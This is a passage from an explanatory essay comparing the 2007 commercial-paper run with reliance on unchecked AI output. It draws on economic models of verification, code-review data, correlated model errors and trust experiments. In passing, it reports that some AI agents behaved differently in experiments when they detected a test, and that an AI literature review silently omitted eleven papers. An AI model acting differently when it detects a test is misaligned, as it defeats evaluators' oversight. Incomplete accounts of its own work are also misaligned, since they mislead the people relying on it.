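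The strongest reason to distrust opacity is that it protects insolvent banks as well as sound ones. A bank that has lost more than its capital can keep borrowing as long as nobody checks its finances, and its losses may grow while it does. Adding capital helps only if someone has a reasonable idea of how large the losses are. Holmstrom acknowledges that people learn little about risks to the whole system when a market discourages questions. He favors larger capital buffers, along with stress tests and other monitoring, which means regulators have to examine the banks because lenders don't.

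### Who still knows how to check?

If few lenders check anything for years, there may not be enough people who know how to check when it becomes necessary. To evaluate a complex security, an investment fund needs records of past loans, models of how borrowers repay and trained analysts, and it can't acquire them quickly. Hanson and Sunderam (2012), in *Are There Too Many Safe Securities?*, show how a market can end up with too little of this capacity even if everyone is rational.

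In their model, investors must decide whether to build the capacity to check securities before they know whether times will be good or bad. Companies then create pools of loans and sell debt and equity to pay for them. Suppose there are 100 pools, each costing 1. Eighty are good and will pay 1.20 each. The other 20 are bad and will pay 0.95 each in good times but 0.70 in bad times. Nobody can tell the pools apart when the securities are first sold, but investors with the capacity to check will find out which are bad before everyone else does.

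| | Good times | Bad times |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a pool | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Completely safe debt that each pool can support | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Money each pool needs from informed investors | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Money all 100 pools need from informed investors | 5 | 30 |

In good times, companies can raise almost all the money for a pool by selling debt that is safe even if the pool is bad. They have little need for informed investors, who therefore earn little, so few investors build the capacity to evaluate pools. If informed investors have only 12 to invest in total, they can support only 40 pools when bad times come. The other 60 don't get made, although they would be worth more than they cost. Uninformed investors won't fund them, because they might have to sell before the pools pay off, and buyers would pay less in case the seller knew more than they did.

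Suppose bad times have a 30 percent chance and it costs 0.09 to build enough capacity to invest 1. In bad times, that 1 would support three and a third more pools, each creating 0.10 of value. The expected benefit is therefore 0.10, slightly more than the cost. But the investor can't capture all of this value. If she earns 0.25 in bad times, her expected earnings from them are only 0.075, and she has to cover the rest of her costs in good times, when there is little for her to do.

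Companies could keep more informed investors in business by selling them riskier securities in good times. Hanson and Sunderam give two reasons why they don't. Once good times arrive, each company saves money by issuing as much safe debt as it can, even if it might have preferred to promise beforehand to issue less. And a company that did pay to support informed investors couldn't stop them from financing its competitors in bad times.

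Hanson and Sunderam therefore propose limiting safe debt in good times. In the example, raising informed capital from 12 to 30 would cost 1.62, and saving 60 pools in bad times would have an expected value of 1.80. If the chance of bad times were only 25 percent, that value would fall to 1.50 and the limit wouldn't be worth imposing. So the case for the limit depends on how often crises happen, which regulators don't know very precisely.

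It also depends on how long it takes to learn to check. Dang and colleagues assume that anyone can investigate at any time for a fixed cost. Hanson and Sunderam's assumption seems closer to what happened in 2008, when the American Securitization Forum, an industry group, reported that potential new investors would first need access to the skills and systems to manage these securities. But the market had some ability to check, since Saleuddin and Jansson found that traders began analyzing late mortgage payments once their old models stopped working.

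Hanson and Sunderam agree with Dang and colleagues that the market in their model would work best if nobody ever investigated, but they don't think it could stay that way. If every investor were uninformed, a few could profit by learning more than the rest, and the others would again have to worry about trading with them.

### How much checking would be best?

The planner in Gorton and Ordoñez's model checks more land than private lenders do, because she also counts the benefit to future borrowers. How much more she checks depends on how long the results stay useful.

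If land has a 90 percent chance of staying the same each period, and the planner values next period's consumption at 95 percent of today's, a check is useful for the equivalent of about seven periods. A check that costs 1 therefore works out to about 0.145 per period. The planner could get private lenders to check as much as she wants by paying about 86 percent of the cost of each check.

With the loan sizes used earlier, private checking happens when the chance that land is good is between about 18 and 88 percent. The planner would check between about 12 and 89 percent. Her upper limit is only slightly higher because land with at least a 90 percent chance of being good already supports a full loan, so checking it could only take loans away from firms with bad land. The model assumes that those firms' projects are as good as anyone else's. Without that assumption, the planner would have reason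 to check much more.

The prospect of a crisis doesn't always strengthen the case for checking. If a shock would restrict loans against average land but not against land known to be good, checking today protects future borrowing. But if the shock would make all the land bad, today's checks would be useless once it hit.

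## Does unchecked AI output share the features that made 2007 sudden?

Someone who relies on AI output makes much the same decision as a lender who accepts collateral without looking at it. Suppose an analyst has an AI system prepare cost estimates for clients. A wrong estimate that she doesn't notice costs her $2,000, and a check that catches every error costs $60. It pays to check if

chance of an error × loss from the error > cost of checking

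so she should check once more than 3 percent of the estimates are wrong. At an error rate of 2 percent, a check saves her $40 on average, and she skips it. If news about the system raises her estimate of the error rate to 4 percent, a check saves her $80. She starts checking everything, although 96 of every 100 estimates are still fine.

Her check probably won't catch every error. If it caught only three-quarters of them, the threshold would be 4 percent, and the same news would leave her undecided.

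She could also stop using the system and prepare the estimates herself. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers with these three options and finds that small changes in the ability of the worker or the AI can make workers switch abruptly among them. Suppose preparing an estimate by hand takes $300 of her time, she makes no mistakes, and she has to redo the AI's estimate whenever she finds an error.

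| Cost of a check | Uses the output unchecked if the error rate is | Checks it if the error rate is | Works by hand if the error rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Below 3.5% | 3.5% to 80% | Above 80% |
| $250 | Below 14.7% | 14.7% to 16.7% | Above 16.7% |
| $280 | Below 15% | Never | Above 15% |

(The first threshold is now above 3 percent because finding an error means another $300 of work.)

The analyst responds to bad news by becoming more careful, but keeps using the system, if checking its answers takes little effort. When checking takes almost as much effort as the work itself, she never checks. She accepts every answer until the error rate reaches 15 percent, then stops using the system, like the ABCP lenders who left without examining anything. A sudden loss of trust is therefore most likely in jobs where verifying an answer takes nearly as much effort as producing one.

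Checking AI output also does more good than checking does in Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom's model, where the seller loses whatever the informed buyer gains. An analyst who catches a wrong estimate saves someone from a loss. So their argument that a money market works better when nobody checks doesn't apply to AI output.

### Why users wouldn't all switch on the same day

Other users have different amounts at stake, so the news that changes the analyst's mind leaves many of theirs unchanged. Suppose users fall into five equal groups, and a check costs each user $60.

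| Loss from a missed error | Error rate above which checking pays | Checks at 2 percent? | Checks at 4 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 30% | No | No |
| $500 | 12% | No | No |
| $2,000 | 3% | No | Yes |
| $8,000 | 0.75% | Yes | Yes |
| $30,000 | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |

When the error rate doubles, the share of users who check rises only from 40 to 60 percent. The lenders who held asset-backed commercial paper in 2007 were much more alike than these users, since many were money funds under the same rules.

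The response can be sharper if users influence one another. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates 400 people who repeatedly choose whether to work alone, accept an AI answer or check it. In a simplified version of the model, the share of people who use AI without checking, u, settles where

u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c)))

Here c is the advantage of being careful, s is how much more attractive unchecked use becomes when everyone else does it, and θ is how strongly people respond to the difference. Sudden tipping is possible only if θ times s exceeds 4.

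With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, if c is 0.30 and most people start out not checking, the formula gives 93 percent unchecked use. At 0.34 the figure is still 82 percent, but at 0.35 it falls to 4 percent, because each person who starts checking makes unchecked use look less normal to everyone else. People would then keep checking until c fell below about 0.26.

Biswas ran the full simulation with values like these, and no such collapse occurred. The simulated users differed in trust, skill and the difficulty of their tasks, which smoothed the change. Seeing others skip checks still raised Biswas's measure of overreliance from about 0.30 to 0.51, and making other people's checks visible reversed the effect. But Biswas chose the strength of social influence instead of measuring it, so we can't use the simulation to judge how close real users are to a tipping point.

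One person's check can also inform everyone who uses the same system. If the analyst finds that her system mishandles a common type of contract and says so publicly, other users can raise their estimates of its error rate without checking anything.

### How much AI output do people check?

The most detailed figures come from one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer asked them to double the pull requests they completed with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. By April 2026 the average developer was producing about twice as many.

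| | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests labeled as written by AI | Near zero | About 90% |
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests, early 2025 = 100 | 100 | 310 |
| Of these, not reviewed by any human | 11 | 99 |

The last row follows from the others. People at the firm reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no human reviewed grew ninefold. Automated reviewers probably looked at most of those. The median human reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

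*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) has a simple formula for what happens when output outgrows the people who can check it:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)

up to a maximum of 1. Here m is the share of checking that machines can do at any scale, V is the available human time, κ is the time each item needs, and G is the number of items. If only humans can write useful comments, m is zero. The firm's pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold and its pull requests 3.1-fold, so the share with human comments should have fallen from 39 percent to about 19 percent. It fell to 21 percent. By the same calculation, the share with any human review should have fallen to 43 percent instead of 68, and quick approvals explain much of the difference.

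Review also took longer. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. Among accepted changes that drew human comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, more than 114 hours at the peak, and still more than 73 hours in 2026.

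None of this caused an obvious drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they didn't make disproportionately many bug fixes after AI-written changes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The firm had also adopted AI unusually eagerly and set no limit on developers' spending on the tools, so review may have changed less elsewhere.

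The 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, covered more than 1,100 professional developers. AI accounted for 42 percent of the code they committed (saved to a project). Ninety-six percent didn't fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48 percent always verified it before committing it. ITPro overstated the problem by reporting that fewer than half reviewed the code, because someone who checks nine changes out of ten doesn't "always" check. Thirty-eight percent said AI code took more effort to review than a colleague's. According to DIGIT, the developers spent about 24 percent of their working week on chores such as reviewing and debugging AI output.

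Developers can distrust AI code and still be right not to check all of it, just as the analyst was when the error rate was 2 percent. This makes them different from the investors of 2007 who checked nothing beyond a top rating.

Figures for text are scarcer. *The Checking Problem* (2026) measured how much AI output people in regulated firms would have to review to keep errors within a limit. If the tool gave no sign of how confident it was, they had to review everything, because they couldn't tell what was safe to skip. If it cited its sources and stated its confidence, reviewing 49 percent kept errors within the limit in 17 of 20 tests. Having the tool verify its own work reduced the figure to 44 percent, but this took 2.3 times as long and was the only setup that exceeded the error limit.

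It also matters who does the checking. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If a tutor spends two hours checking a handout for 300 students, that takes far less time than having each student check it for ten minutes, which adds up to 50 hours. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written materials in a university course, recommends having a tutor check the materials and naming the tutor on the label. It also recommends disclosing that AI wrote the material, since students' accounts suggest that this prompted them to look more closely.

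### Earlier comparisons with debt

Several people have described unchecked AI work as a kind of debt. Werner Vogels, the chief technology officer of Amazon Web Services, has used the term "verification debt," according to ITPro. The AI Economist's *The Subprime Code Crisis* warns of hidden debt in AI-generated code, and the blog post *AI and the mortgage debt crisis of 2008* (2026) draws the mortgage comparison in its title. A warning about a 2007-style run published by interest.co.nz concerns the loans that finance the AI boom, not the quality of AI output.

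*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) presents a formal model based on the work of Hyman Minsky, an economist who argued that calm periods encourage risky borrowing. The debt in the model is the stock of AI-assisted work that people couldn't reproduce, verify or correct on their own. After each period without a crisis, people lower their estimate of the risk by a fixed fraction.

Suppose the analyst revises her estimate of the error rate this way, by 10 percent a period, starting from 4 percent. After three quiet periods her estimate is 2.9 percent, and she stops checking. After ten it is 1.4 percent. One crisis then raises it to about 11 percent, so she loses in one period the confidence she built over ten. If the periods seemed quiet only because she missed the errors, she would be wrong to relax. In Meng's model, the true risk rises while people feel safer.

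But Meng doesn't predict a run. In the model, people under pressure to keep up their output respond to an AI failure by using more AI to repair it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole conference, Brunnermeier (2026) asks when people can reasonably rely on something they don't understand. His example is aspirin, which went on sale in 1899, about seven decades before anyone explained how it worked. People could rely on it because its effects were stable and scientific institutions had tested them. He thinks AI agents are harder to trust on this basis because they can adapt, and some have behaved differently in experiments when they detected signs of a test.

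Nobody seems to have applied Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom's theory to AI output, so the comparison below extends it well beyond the market they designed it for.

### Shared models and shared errors

Like pooling mortgages, asking several AI systems the same question gives little protection if they all go wrong together.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The average of three equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 is about as accurate as the average of 1.2 independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.2, three are equivalent to about 2.1. Even an unlimited number of models with a correlation of 0.77 would be equivalent to only 1.3.

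Voting among models can even make things worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but a user would have had no way of knowing which one. (With 15 models and multiple-choice questions, some of those correct answers were probably luck.)

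*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. If that pattern holds, more accurate models won't make shared errors less common. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference in shared error between pairs from the same family and other pairs. Across all pairs, the average correlation between errors was at least 0.64 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. In that test, a user who switched to another developer's model would have met many of the same mistakes.

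Shared errors also weaken automated checks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two humans, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second human would. The AI reviewers were still useful, since 81.8 percent of the points that only they raised were correct.

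Suppose an AI system makes errors in 10 percent of the analyst's estimates, and she thinks an automated reviewer catches 80 percent of those errors. She expects errors to remain in 2 percent of the estimates, so she skips her own $60 check. If the reviewer is prone to some of the same errors as the first system and catches only half, errors remain in 5 percent, and she should be checking. An investor who relied on a rating in 2007 was in a similar position if the rating model and the issuer were wrong about house prices in the same way.

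But shared errors don't have to cause losses at the same time. Two models may both misread a rule of Colombian law, and the error does harm only when someone asks about that rule. A fall in house prices, however, hurt millions of borrowers within a few years. The closest equivalent for AI would be a security flaw or a faulty update in a widely used model, which, as Brunnermeier notes, would simultaneously affect everyone who depends on the model.

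### Old work and too few reviewers

ABCP lenders who lost confidence could shed most of their exposure within weeks by letting their notes mature. Unchecked AI work doesn't expire, so a firm that loses confidence in it is still exposed to errors in the work it has already used. Suppose the analyst's firm has relied on 10,000 unchecked estimates and then learns that the system is less accurate than the firm thought. Checking them all at $60 each would cost $600,000. If each check took an hour, five people would need about a year.

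*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) explains why this backlog tends to grow. Computing power keeps making AI output cheaper, but checking it still depends on scarce experts and on waiting to see how things turn out. Firms under pressure to automate therefore use unverified work. MIT Sloan quotes Christian Catalini, who co-wrote the paper, comparing the hidden risk to the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading systems failed in ways people didn't fully understand at the time.

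Academic publishing has the same imbalance. Kostakos (2026) observes in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects AI systems eventually to both write and review the papers.

As in Hanson and Sunderam's model of finance, training more experts takes time. But a shortage of reviewers doesn't necessarily make a loss of trust more sudden. In the example with five groups of users, demand for checks rises by half when the error rate goes from 2 to 4 percent. If this pushes the price of a check from $60 to $120, checking is worthwhile for the $2,000 group only when the error rate is above 6 percent. They go back to using the output unchecked, despite their doubts, because checking is too expensive.

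This changes if someone requires a check, because a firm that can't find a reviewer then has to stop using AI for that job, however accurate the system is.

### Failures that nobody notices

The analyst can revise her estimate of the error rate only if she finds out about errors, and some are hard to see. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers gave an AI model a set of papers to review. Its review looked competent at first, but it had left out eleven of the papers. A reader without the list would probably never have noticed.

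*Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) uses the term "confidence laundering" for weak analysis that people trust because it looks professional. An AI system can produce a neat regression table whether or not the method behind it makes sense. Biswas simulates a similar problem by assuming that people learn the truth about the AI only when they verify an answer. Otherwise, they get a less reliable and overly optimistic signal.

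Other failures are obvious. According to Built In's *AI-Generated Code Is Creating a New Kind of Safety Risk*, a misconfigured database at Moltbook, an online platform, exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens and 35,000 email addresses. The founder had let an AI write all the code and never read it. *Developers Trust AI Code. They Also Don't Trust It. Both Are True* describes a March 2026 survey of 500 American engineers and engineering leaders for the software company Qodo. Eighty-nine percent of their organizations had suffered at least one AI-related incident in a live system, and a quarter had suffered a full outage caused by AI-generated code. Qodo's report is about tools for catching such mistakes, so these figures deserve some caution.

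The resemblance to 2007 is closest when mistakes stay hidden, as in a plausible analysis that nobody will ever test. Rising house prices had hidden bad subprime loans in much the same way. By contrast, programmers learn about many of their AI's mistakes within hours because the program doesn't run.

### When someone else insists on a check

Rules about ratings and doubts about sponsors' guarantees made the lenders of 2007 act together. Insurers and large clients could have a similar effect on AI users.

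Suppose an insurer covers $1,800 of the $2,000 loss from each wrong estimate. The analyst then has only $200 at stake, so she doesn't check unless the error rate is above 30 percent. If the insurer stops covering unverified AI work, her threshold drops to 3 percent. At an error rate of 4 percent, she starts checking even though the AI hasn't changed. An insurer that changed its terms for thousands of firms on the same day could make them all start checking at once, however much their circumstances differed.

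A court ruling that made firms liable for unchecked output could do the same, and so could a big client that demanded proof of review from all its suppliers. None of the studies above measures such pressure, so these are only possibilities. But Brunnermeier says it is reasonable to rely on experts partly because courts and regulators can punish failure.

### No reason to leave first

The lenders of 2007 could demand their money back. Someone who loses faith in an AI system can cancel a subscription, but she has no principal to recover, and canceling early gives her no advantage over people who cancel later. Holders of USDC who redeemed their tokens at full value left less for everyone else, whereas if half the users of an AI model leave, the rest get the same answers as before. Users might compete for the few people who can check the model's work, but those who can't get a check only have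 to wait or do without one.

The user also doesn't normally face a trading partner who profits from knowing more than she does. Security is an exception, because an attacker can study code that its owner never read and profit from the flaws.

The sale of AI-assisted work is another exception. Kostakos writes that reviewers used to treat polished prose as a sign of careful thought, and that AI can now produce the polish without the thought. Suppose a consulting report is worth $500 to a client if a human has checked it and $300 if not, and the check costs the consultant $150. Clients can't tell which reports were checked, so if half were, they pay $400 for any report. A consultant keeps $250 of that after paying for a check, or all $400 by skipping it. Honest consultants therefore have little reason to go on checking, and as they stop, the price falls toward $300. Clients and consultants together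 lose $50 on each unchecked report, because a check would have added $200 of value for $150. This is adverse selection of the kind Holmstrom worries about, but here it would drive out careful work gradually instead of stopping trade overnight.

Frequent small errors also protect AI users from shocks, whereas ABCP investors in 2007 had no recent defaults to learn from. A new AI user who has found one error in 50 answers and an experienced one who has found 20 in 1,000 both estimate the error rate at 2 percent. If the next answer is wrong, the new user's estimate rises to 3.9 percent, enough to make her start checking in the $2,000 example. The experienced user's rises only to 2.1 percent. A type of failure that neither has seen before could still alarm them both.

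Finally, a firm that gives up AI can lose a lot of output, whereas a money fund that stopped buying overnight ABCP lost little interest and could put its cash somewhere safer the same day. He et al.'s main estimate is that AI had raised the output of developers at the firm they studied by 46 percent, so those developers would produce about a third less if they went back to working without it.

Going back to working without AI may also become harder. Brunnermeier compares reliance on AI to reliance on satellite navigation, which has left people less able to find their way without it. He suggests that central banks run stress tests in which a widely used model fails or its provider suddenly withdraws it, to see whether banks could switch to a rival or an older version and keep their critical functions running.

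## How have people reacted when AI failures came to light?

When the analyst in the last section learned that her AI system made more mistakes than she had thought, she could check its estimates or go back to preparing them by hand. Real users can also say they trust the system less but keep using it as before. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that people may suspect an answer needs checking and still rely on it, or reject an answer without finding anything wrong. Nearly all the experiments they reviewed measured whether people relied on the AI, but few measured suspicion or checking directly.

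The comparison with 2007 depends heavily on which of these reactions people have. A money fund manager who complained about a commercial paper program but kept renewing its notes did the program no harm.

### Abandoning a better forecaster

In the best-known experiment, which predates today's language models, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015, *Algorithm Aversion*) asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers and forecast how well applicants would do. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw how each applicant had actually done. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for the next ten rounds.

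People who had watched the model make forecasts were much less likely to choose it, which cost them money. The average participant would have earned $1.78 with the model's forecasts and $1.38 with their own. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among people who had watched the model. People's own mistakes were larger than the model's, but seeing them did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

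Dietvorst and colleagues ran four more studies, including two about airline passengers in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both human and model forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even so, people who had seen both were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its forecasts.

Ordinary mistakes drove people away from what was still their best option, which is the reaction a run on AI would need. But the participants had to commit to one forecaster for all ten rounds. They couldn't check the model's work or overrule individual forecasts, so those with doubts could only abandon it. The analyst could check the AI's work, and she gave up on it at a moderate error rate only when checking took nearly as much effort as doing the work.

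### Language models that keep being wrong

People seem to be much more patient with chatbots. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions about science, probability and logic, then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Depending on the student, it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often the 123 students in the final sample adopted the model's answer when it differed from their own.

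| The model's record in the first four conversations | First conversation | Fourth conversation | Fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

The students learned from the feedback, but 61 percent of those who had seen four wrong answers in a row still accepted the fifth. By chance, about 40 percent would have switched. The fifth question was one the student had been especially unsure about, which probably explains why the figures rose again. People are most likely to ask an AI system when they don't know the answer, so the fifth conversation may be more realistic than the fourth.

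These students did notice that something was wrong, and afterwards rated the model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the model that had always been right. Asking people whether they trusted the system would therefore have given a misleading picture of how much they relied on it.

Without feedback, people did not learn which model to follow. In their summary of all four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who received feedback followed a consistently accurate model 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, and they conclude that the two models were equally persuasive. In one experiment, people also followed language models more often than human advisers (83 versus 65 percent), the reverse of what we would expect from the 2015 results.

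*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested explanations that contained reasoning errors. Participants who spotted the error reported much lower trust than those who missed it, whose trust was close to the level for sound explanations. Distrust may also have led some participants to spot the error, since people who already distrust a system probably read its explanations more carefully.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. To measure reliance, they then had participants bid money for the chance to use the tool themselves. Participants earned $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and who cared only about the expected payoff, would bid $0.50 times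 that rate.

| Failures in ten attempts | Bid that matches the tool's record | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Between the first row and the last, the tool's success rate fell by 44 percent and the average bid by only 22 percent. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own skill. These averages show no sign of a sudden collapse, but they don't rule one out. The average bid would have fallen by the same amount if about a fifth of the participants had given up on the tool entirely and the rest had not changed their bids.

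Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, because a tool that fails at something easy seems unpredictable. The average bids in the two cases were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that could be due to chance.

The timing of errors may affect trust too, but *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found little research on this and conflicting results. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, trust declined over one series of cases but stayed fairly stable over the other, so repeated errors don't always reduce trust steadily.

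### Do people start checking?

A few experiments recorded how often people checked AI answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing users how unsure a language model was. When the display marked uncertainty about particular relations within an answer, people made about twice as many web searches when the AI was wrong as when it was right. They also clicked on links for 20 percent of wrong answers and 12 percent of right ones. With no display, or one that marked uncertainty word by word, they didn't check wrong answers noticeably more than right ones. People will check if something shows them where to look, but they don't seem to notice on their own which answers are wrong.

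General warnings do much less. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, telling participants to stay skeptical and check every piece of advice improved their performance in only one of four experiments. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied 500 people who might use language models for health information. Those who read about the risks reported about 13 percent less trust than those who didn't, but were no more confident about deciding when to use the models.

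Blanchard and colleagues found the same pattern in their review. Notices that an AI system can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects, while descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. Citing sources also helped, because a source makes an answer easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), the 308 participants relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources, but explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

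If people learn from a scandal only that AI makes mistakes, the scandal is much like these general warnings. We expect it to lower people's reported trust more than it changes their behavior. But news that a system fails at a specific task gives them something to act on.

### Does distrust spread, and does it last?

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use what appeared to be one AI system for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. People carried about a third of their opinion of the system's accuracy from one task to the next. Those who rated it 10 percentage points more accurate at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. A careful user would have judged the system afresh each time, because its accuracy differed from task to task.

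People also revised their estimates in the right direction after each result, but only about half as much as the evidence justified. The new user in the last section started checking after one more mistake raised her estimate of the error rate from 2 to 3.9 percent. If she revised it by only half as much, she would reach about 2.96 percent, just short of her 3 percent threshold.

Distrust can also spread between systems. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues in which more than 3,000 people read about wrong decisions in government welfare programs. An AI's mistake lowered people's opinion of other AI systems more than a human official's mistake lowered their opinion of other officials. *The AI Double Standard* itself tested reactions to harmful behavior and also found that people judged all AI systems for what one had done. Richardson, Sachin and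 Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, report that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

These results resemble the first weeks of the commercial paper runs, when trouble at any program made lenders wary of all of them. But people in Longoni's experiments were reading short descriptions of officials and machines they would never deal with. They could lower their opinion of AI in general without losing anything, whereas people who give up a tool that saves them hours of work every week lose that time.

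There is less evidence about how long distrust lasts. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, gave 294 South Korean investors three rounds of advice from an automated adviser in an invented scenario. For some, the second recommendation lost money. Their trust and their intention to keep using the adviser fell sharply, but by the end of the third round their trust had risen above its starting level.

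| What happened in the second round | Trust after round one (out of 7) | Trust after round three |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| An error, followed by an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| An error with no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

The explanation sped up the recovery, but trust also rose in the group that had seen no error, so growing familiarity with the task may explain much of the increase. The session took 15 to 20 minutes and nobody lost real money, so this isn't good evidence about how an investor would feel a month after losing some.

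In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students used GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, first in a lecture and then for a longer project. After the lecture, 49 percent trusted it more and 17 percent trusted it less. Among those whose trust had risen, 49 percent trusted it even more after the project, but 40 percent trusted it less. The latter lost trust through using the tool, without a public failure.

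Users' accounts of AI mistakes vary just as much. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 percent of participants said that encountering invented information had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a minor loss and 31 percent a significant one. Some of the last group had never heard of the problem and probably lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. One participant reported becoming suspicious, "but I still don't use ChatGPT any less." *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) collected comments from people who had seen a chatbot invent something and apologize. About 18 percent of the comments expressed outright distrust, about 15 percent mentioned that the writer would use AI differently, and another 20 percent accepted that AI can make mistakes.

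### Less trusted and more used

Software developers are the clearest example of trust in AI falling while its use rises. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, surveys them every year, and *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) summarizes the 2025 responses of more than 49,000 people. According to The Decoder, the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76 percent in 2024 to 84 percent in 2025. Over the same year, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43 to 33 percent. Tech.co's *Survey* reports that the share with a favorable view of AI tools fell from 77 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2024 and 60 percent in 2025.

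Most of these people were active users. In the 2025 survey, 47 percent used AI tools daily, 18 percent weekly and 14 percent monthly or less, while only about 5 percent were planning to start. Doubts about agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision, were also common. In ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 87 percent of respondents were concerned about the accuracy of the information agents provide.

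The two trends are compatible. A developer who expects one suggestion in five to be wrong may distrust the tool and still save time with it, because she can test each suggestion and discard the bad ones.

The surveys are limited because respondents choose to take part and may not represent developers in general, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns. Stack Overflow also changed its question in 2025, from whether people used AI tools to how often they used them. Because different people answer each year, we can't tell how many individuals lost trust while using the tools more.

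In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, says the gap between adoption of AI and confidence in it is affecting how quickly it can spread within companies. If he is right, distrust may slow the growth of AI use long before use starts to fall.

Opinion outside programming has not turned sharply either. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) compares expressions of trust and distrust in generative AI in 230,576 Reddit posts from 2022 to 2025. The two were nearly balanced throughout, with slightly more trust, and the balance shifted around major model releases. Reddit users are not typical of the public, but a sudden and lasting loss of confidence among them should have shown up in the data.

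### Invented court cases

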